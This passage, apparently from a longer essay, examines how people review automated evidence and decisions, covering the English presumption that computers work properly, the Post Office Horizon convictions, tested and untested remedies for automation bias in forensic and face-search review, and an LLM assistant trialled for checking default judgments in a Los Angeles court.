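Neither remedy covers the analyst's choices. Before running such a program, she usually has to decide how many people contributed to the mixture, and sometimes whether a faint signal is DNA or noise. If she already knows the suspect's profile, she may favour choices that fit it, and the program will then calculate precisely from biased inputs. The developer knows nothing about those choices, so the defence has to question the analyst and ask for her notes.

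### How England came to presume that computers work

English law once had a stricter rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, concluded in 1997 that this was becoming impractical as systems grew more complex. Parliament repealed the section, and from 2000 the courts fell back on an older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments. It works like this:

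1. The prosecution produces a computer record.
2. The court presumes that the computer was working properly.
3. The defendant can displace the presumption by pointing to some evidence of a fault.
4. The prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable.

In theory this asks little of the defendant, who doesn't have to prove that the computer failed. It may be reasonable for a breath-testing device or a shop till. The third step becomes a problem when the system is large and belongs to the accuser, because the accuser has the error logs and access to the engineers who understand them.

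The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. Suppose 10,000 branches use an accounting system. In one year a bug creates a false shortfall at ten of them, and the managers of twenty others steal. A court needs to know what share of the shortfalls are false, and here it is a third, even though the system worked correctly at 99.9 percent of the branches.

Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. There is no equivalent rule for a person who reads the output and agrees with it.

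### The Post Office prosecutions

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch had less cash than it should, the Post Office often demanded the money from the branch manager. Some managers were prosecuted, many of them by the Post Office itself. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon.

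Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010 she blamed the branch's computer system, Horizon, and her lawyers pressed for more information about it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the manager knowing.

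The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown on screen as a real loss that the manager had to explain. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in 2024.

The presumption was only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. The Court of Appeal based its decision on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew. If the Post Office had handed over its records of known bugs, defendants would have had the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption. But the presumption made it easier to withhold those records, since a prosecutor who can presume that a computer was working has no need to look for faults. The presumption could also affect people who never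 had a trial, because many managers pleaded guilty, often to false accounting, when they could see no way to prove that the system was wrong.

Horizon also shows how human checks can repeat a machine's error. Post Office auditors visited branches and counted the cash independently, but the shortfall was the difference between their count and Horizon's figure for how much cash should have been there. A careful count could not expose a bug in Horizon's figure.

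The managers' own signatures had the same flaw as evidence. At the end of each accounting period, managers had to confirm the branch's figures before they could continue trading as normal. Some declared that the cash matched when it didn't, because they could not find the discrepancy or afford to pay it. Prosecutors then used the declaration as evidence of dishonesty. It showed only that the manager had signed a false figure, but a jury that had already heard about the shortfall could easily take it as proof that money was missing.

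### The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It wanted to focus on evidence that software generates and leave out ordinary digital material such as text messages and social media posts. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

The distinction is close to Roth's, and borderline cases test it in the same way. A text message is a person's statement that a phone has stored, while Horizon's shortfall was a calculation. A record of when the message arrived falls somewhere between the two, and in some trials the arrival time is what matters.

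Bringing back section 69 would be the simplest reform, but it would require proof that computers were working properly in thousands of cases where nobody doubts them. In 2021, the barrister Paul Marshall and several colleagues published a more selective proposal. The party relying on a system would first disclose its records of known faults, changes and audits. If those records raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. The side that holds the information would therefore have to act first. A well-run organisation could do this fairly easily because it should be keeping those records anyway, and a court would have reason to be careful with evidence from an organisation that had none.

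For a face match like Dunn's, an English court would learn about the program's known errors from this kind of disclosure. The disclosure would cover the officer's confirmation only if the records also showed when she opened the result and what was on her screen.

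## Which ways of arranging human review work, and what do they cost?

No known arrangement makes a reviewer fully independent of a machine's answer. The best-tested remedy is to have people record a judgement before they see the output, but in a study of experts this changed their decisions only slightly. Researchers have recommended several other remedies without testing them on automated output. Stopping a machine from acting too early is easier, since that mostly means delaying its action. But the delay slows every case, and it helps only when the machine is wrong and the reviewer notices.

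| Remedy against the machine's influence | Tested on automated output? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the output | Yes | People may ignore good advice |
| Hiding scores and shuffling candidates | Only in part | Slower searches and less information |
| Adding known-innocent faces | No | Finding people who look similar enough |
| Blind verification by a second examiner | No, though Dutch police use it | More examiners for each match |
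| Expanded sequential unmasking | No | Someone has to filter the information |

### Recording a judgement first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this remedy with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible problems in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw an AI's answers alongside each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then saw the AI's answers and could change theirs. The researchers took the majority view of at least ten other radiologists as the correct answer.

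| | AI alone | Saw the AI's answers at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Reported a problem that the AI had flagged | – | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut problems when the AI was right | – | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut problems when the AI was wrong | – | 62% | 66% |

Judging first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so judging first did not clearly take longer. However, individual times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate delay.

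The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. They kept 95 percent of the answers that the AI disagreed with, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. By contrast, judging first did not protect people's final answers in Agudo and colleagues' experiments. Expertise may explain the difference, since the radiologists were doing their own job, unlike the people judging guilt.

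A reviewer's first judgement can be useful in court even if it doesn't improve the final one. If the officer who reviewed Dunn's match had written "no scar, probably a different man" before seeing the program's answer, Dunn's lawyer could ask why she changed her mind. A judge could also treat her first answer as separate from the program's.

But this is harder to arrange for a face search than for an X-ray. The officer can describe the thief's face before she sees any candidates, but she would never have seen Dunn's photograph if the program had not picked it. To compare the two faces without knowing how he was rated, she needs a list that doesn't reveal which candidate the program rated highest.

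### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, suggest a procedure for reviewing fingerprint search results. A colleague runs the search and puts the candidates in random order. The examiner compares them and records a conclusion, and only then sees the original ranks and scores. If these change her mind, she has to document and justify the change.

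Police forces have been cautious about removing scores and shuffling candidate lists. *Toward better AFIS practice in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the Dutch national police's fingerprint system, which Riemen manages. The system hid candidates' names from examiners but still showed the scores. The police were considering both changes but wanted more research first.

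The existing evidence does not settle whether examiners should get candidate lists in random order with the scores hidden. In Dror and Wertheim's experiment, examiners made more false identifications on shuffled lists of ten candidates, but they thought the computer had ranked the candidates in that order. So the experiment shows how a misleading order can affect examiners, but not how they would perform if they knew the order was random. In the face-search experiment with random scores, the scores changed how similar the faces looked to people but not whom they picked. Hiding the score might therefore make the comparison fairer without changing many decisions.

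Shuffling also slows down an examiner who stops once she finds the match. Suppose 95 percent of the matches a search finds are at the top of a list of twenty. If she starts at the top, she will usually need one comparison. On a shuffled list, she will need ten or eleven on average. If she has to examine all twenty anyway, shuffling adds no time and might stop her from skimming the lower-ranked candidates.

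### Adding people who cannot be the culprit

Everyone on an ordinary candidate list is a possible suspect, so an officer who picks the wrong person may never find out. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* proposes adding similar-looking people to the list who were dead when the crime happened, so that picking one of them would be an obvious mistake.

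The known mistakes could also help a department estimate the hidden ones. Suppose each list contains one real candidate and five dead people, all of whom resemble the culprit equally well. When the candidate is innocent and the officer picks someone, the pick should be a dead person five times out of six. If officers pick dead people in 50 searches, they have probably also picked about ten innocent candidates.

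The weakness of this estimate is that it assumes the innocent candidate and the dead people look equally like the person sought. A program that has searched two million photographs will usually find a closer lookalike than a department can find in a small collection of photographs of dead people. The innocent candidate will then stand out, as an innocent suspect can in a photo line-up, and the estimate will be too low.

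Quigley-McBride and colleagues summarise research in which novices compared a fingerprint with several prints instead of only the suspect's. This made them more cautious about declaring a match, which would protect innocent people but could let more culprits go. Researchers have not tested this approach on face search results. Longer lists tend to produce more errors, so adding faces could make the task harder.

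### A second examiner who does not know the first answer

In *blind verification*, a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI examiners who checked the identification of Brandon Mayfield knew the first conclusion and agreed with it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite studies finding that people who know a colleague's conclusion tend to agree with it. They also describe a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusions 10 percent of the time, so a second examiner might also catch lapses unrelated to bias.

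The Dutch police use the following procedure:

1. One examiner submits the mark to the search system and does not assess the results.
2. Another examiner compares the mark with the candidates. If he finds no match, he adjusts the search and runs it again, and a third examiner can repeat the process.
3. If someone finds a match, two more examiners check it separately. Each of them analyses the mark before seeing the suggested print.
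4. If those two disagree, three others examine the mark and discuss it. If they can't agree either, the most cautious opinion stands.

A difficult mark can therefore require eight examiners. The police often skip the final stage because they have already identified the same person from other prints, but every match still needs two full examinations after someone finds it. A national fingerprint service may have enough staff for this, but a small police department with one officer handling face searches may not.

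The procedure also has a weakness. An examiner in the third step receives only one print, so she can infer that somebody thought it matched. Mixing in prints known not to match would make that inference less reliable. The EU AI Act's two-person rule has a similar weakness.

Blind verification removes the influence of a colleague's answer, but both examiners still compare the mark with a print that a computer chose for its similarity. No one has measured how often blind verification catches a wrong match from a large database.

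### Sequential unmasking

*Sequential unmasking* is a procedure in which an examiner records a judgement before seeing information that could bias it. Researchers first designed it for comparisons such as fingerprints, in which the examiner documents the features of the mark before she sees the suspect's print. In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded it to cover any forensic decision. Their version uses three criteria:

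- **Biasing power** is how strongly the information could push the examiner towards a conclusion.
- **Objectivity** is how little room there is to interpret the information in different ways.
- **Relevance** is how much the examiner needs the information for the task.

The examiner starts with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing information. She sees the more biasing information later, and some of it she never sees. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a detective, who should watch camera footage before reading what eyewitnesses said.

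Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. High ratings are reasons to delay the information or leave it out. These are some of their suggested ratings for fingerprint work:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ranks and other output from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
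| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Examiners who see the same number from a computer can disagree about what it means, which may explain the high subjectivity rating for the computer's output. In Dillon's case, for example, people interpreted a "93% match" differently.

#### Does the order of information matter?

Nobody has yet shown that the full procedure protects people from a machine's influence, and two studies of other kinds of information give reasons to doubt that it does. Oberlader and Verschuere (*Bias is persistent*, 2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, to assess the risk that a man imprisoned for rape would reoffend. Participants completed a short risk scale and learned that it rated his risk below average. They then said whether their own assessment would be higher, lower or the same.

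Some participants also read details that the scale did not use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. Of those who read the details before completing the scale, 76 percent departed from its result, compared with 72 percent of those who read them afterwards and 48 percent of those who never saw them. The results favoured, by about 7.5 to 1, the conclusion that delaying the details had no benefit. That ratio fell to less than 3 to 1 when the researchers left out people who had filled in the scale incorrectly, so a small benefit is still possible.

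*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* had a similar result with gunshot deaths. Participants who had reached a conclusion from the autopsy and then learned the circumstances of the death changed their conclusion to fit those circumstances.

These studies suggest that withholding information works better than delaying it. If an officer doesn't need the program's score, never showing it to her would be safer. But neither study tested whether people resist a machine's answer. In the risk study, the standard was an established scale, and people abandoned it because of other information. The full procedure also asks people to document and explain any change of mind, which might make them more careful.

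Someone other than the examiner has to filter the information, and that person must understand the task well enough to know what the examiner can do without. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it is still unclear how to apply the procedure at crime scenes, where investigators would have to form an impression before anyone told them what had happened. The effort could still help in court. In research that Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite, mock jurors gave an expert's testimony more weight when they learned that she had taken steps to reduce bias.

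### Making the machine wait

Four arrangements address the risk that a machine will act too early. The case for them is based more on the failures in Michigan, Baltimore and elsewhere than on experiments.

**A required human act.** The process cannot take a step that is hard to undo until a person has done something specific. In Dunn's case, the program would not alert patrol cars until the officer had listed the matching features. A written list is better than a click on "confirm" because she can click without looking. The requirement also has to cover every route to the harmful step, including copies like the one the Baltimore County principal received.

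**A short hold** makes the process wait for a set time so that someone can stop it. A three-minute hold on the principal's copy would have been enough in Baltimore, because the reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. An agency has to decide what happens if nobody looks in time. A warning about a gun should probably go ahead, while an order to take someone's wages should lapse. If unreviewed orders took effect, a busy office could end up leaving every decision to the machine.

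**Preservation in place of deletion** makes the first step reversible, so a later review can still correct it. Examples are storing a copy of a removed video and freezing a disputed payment before an agency takes the money permanently. A freeze can still do lasting harm if the person needs the money for rent.

**Sampling closed cases.** Nobody complains when a machine wrongly finds nothing, so an agency has to look for those errors itself. It can have people decide a random sample of closed cases again. If 300 sampled cases contain no errors, the agency can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. Sampling does little for people outside the sample unless the agency uses what it learns to reopen similar cases.

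The same method works for decisions that people made. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 debt collection cases that a Los Angeles court had decided in favour of the collectors. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. With three readers per case and about 14 minutes per reading, the audit would have taken around 130 hours.

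### When is it worth reviewing before acting?

A simple rule can help an agency decide whether the machine should wait. Review before action is worth it when:

e × c × h > d

Here *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, *h* is the part of an error's harm that later correction cannot undo, and *d* is the cost of review and delay per case. The left side is the average lasting harm a review prevents.

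Suppose a machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors, and each error does 100 units of lasting harm. The review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 units of harm per case, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. If automation bias halves the share of errors the reviewer catches, the review prevents only 0.6 units per case.

| | Catches 60% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
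|---|---|---|
| Lasting harm prevented per case | 1.2 units | 0.6 units |
| Lasting harm that remains per case | 0.8 units | 1.4 units |
| Worth it if review and delay cost 1 unit? | Yes | No |

Acting without any review would leave 2 units of lasting harm per case, so the right-hand column is not a reason to skip review. The agency could instead improve the review, make the step reversible or stop automating it.

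The values also affect one another. In the pathology experiments reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people moved their estimates further toward the AI's advice when they were short of time. If a manager speeds up reviews to save money, reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors.

The rule leaves out the harm done when a reviewer overturns a correct answer. Because the machine is right in 98 percent of cases, even a low rate of these mistakes matters. If she overturns 1 percent of correct answers and each mistake does 50 units of harm, she adds 0.98 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.49 units of harm per case. This reduces the benefit of her review from 1.2 units to 0.71, or from 0.6 to 0.11 if she is strongly biased.

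Face matches are different because a much larger share may be wrong. In the earlier invented example, 80 of 100 matches were wrong, and a strongly swayed officer still rejected 44 of them. If a wrongful stop does 100 units of lasting harm, her review prevents an average of 44 units per match. The police should therefore wait for her review before sending an alert about a stolen drill, even though her confirmation would be weak evidence in court.

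The rule treats harm to one person and inconvenience to another as interchangeable, so a small saving for thousands of people could outweigh a wrongful arrest. Most people would not accept that as a reason for the arrest. The rule works better for choosing between procedures than for deciding what an agency may do to someone.

### A court assistant in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles court whose cases Worledge and colleagues audited is working with them on a system to help its staff. Each year, the court reviews up to 30,000 requests for *default judgments* in debt collection cases. A default judgment is a ruling made when the defendant has not responded. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages.

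The Default Assistant, built on a large language model, gives the reviewer four things for each part of a requirement:

- a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied"
- a short explanation
- quotations or tables from the case file
- a link to the page each one came from

The system first selects quotations, checks that they appear in the file, and discards any it cannot find. It then writes the explanation from the remaining quotations. Staff attorneys and judges make the decisions.

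Including a quotation with an answer makes it easier to check, which is more useful than making it sound convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to rely on an AI more often, largely when it was wrong, and did not improve their accuracy. But a quotation helps more with some mistakes than others. A reviewer can quickly check a quoted payment date, but she may have to search the whole file to check a claim that a document is missing.

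#### What the researchers measured

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly divided them into a group with the assistant and a group without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant also needed about a quarter less time, or roughly 37 seconds per requirement compared with 49. Average accuracy across the seven requirements was:

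| Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The students did better than the assistant alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. They did much better than the people in the face-matching experiments, who were far less accurate than an accurate program. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, probably because they could check its answers against the file. But they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right.

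The assistant's improvements in accuracy mainly helped the debt collectors. In roughly nine in ten of the errors it prevented, students had been wrongly rejecting a requirement that the debt collector had met. The share of real defects that students caught rose less, from about 75 to 84 percent. For defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, it rose from eight of 11 to nine of 11. Preventing wrongful rejections is a real improvement, but the absent defendants most need a careful reviewer.

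The balance could be different in the court. The students were strict, but the court had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, even though six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Staff who rarely reject anything have more real defects left to find. They also have more experience and less time than the students, and they might rely on the assistant more after months of use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court to find out. They did not test whether the students would have done better by judging each requirement before seeing the recommendation.

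### Should a person stay if the machine is more accurate?

Human review can make a machine's decisions worse, which raises the question of why a person should have the final say. The veterinary AI was more accurate alone than the radiologists who used it. Oberlader and Verschuere cite research in which professionals regularly overrode established risk scales, almost always to rate someone as more dangerous, and made the predictions less accurate. Such a mistake can keep someone in prison, and it does not help the prisoner that a human made it.

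The comparison's reliability depends on how accuracy is measured. The veterinary study measured agreement with other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves. A machine that does well in a test can also do badly after conditions change, and an agency that has removed its reviewers may be slow to notice. Reviewing a sample of cases would address this problem with less work than reviewing every case.

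Another reply is that someone has to be accountable. This is a good reason to name a person who must answer for the system, but that person could be the official who chose it and set its limits.

The right to contest a decision is a stronger reason to keep people involved. Someone who objects can supply facts that the machine never had, such as Dillon's scar or the payslips that would disprove Mia's debt. A reviewer who considers those facts has independent information, which the reviewers in many of the experiments lacked. The reviewer can also explain the result to the person who objected and change it if the rule doesn't fit the case.

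An agency could therefore drop routine confirmation where it has shown that human reviewers lower accuracy, and have them hear objections and check samples of decisions instead. This would suit decisions that the agency can fully reverse. It would be dangerous for an arrest, since the suspect can object only after it has happened. The arrangement also depends on whether the people affected know about the decision and can respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases.
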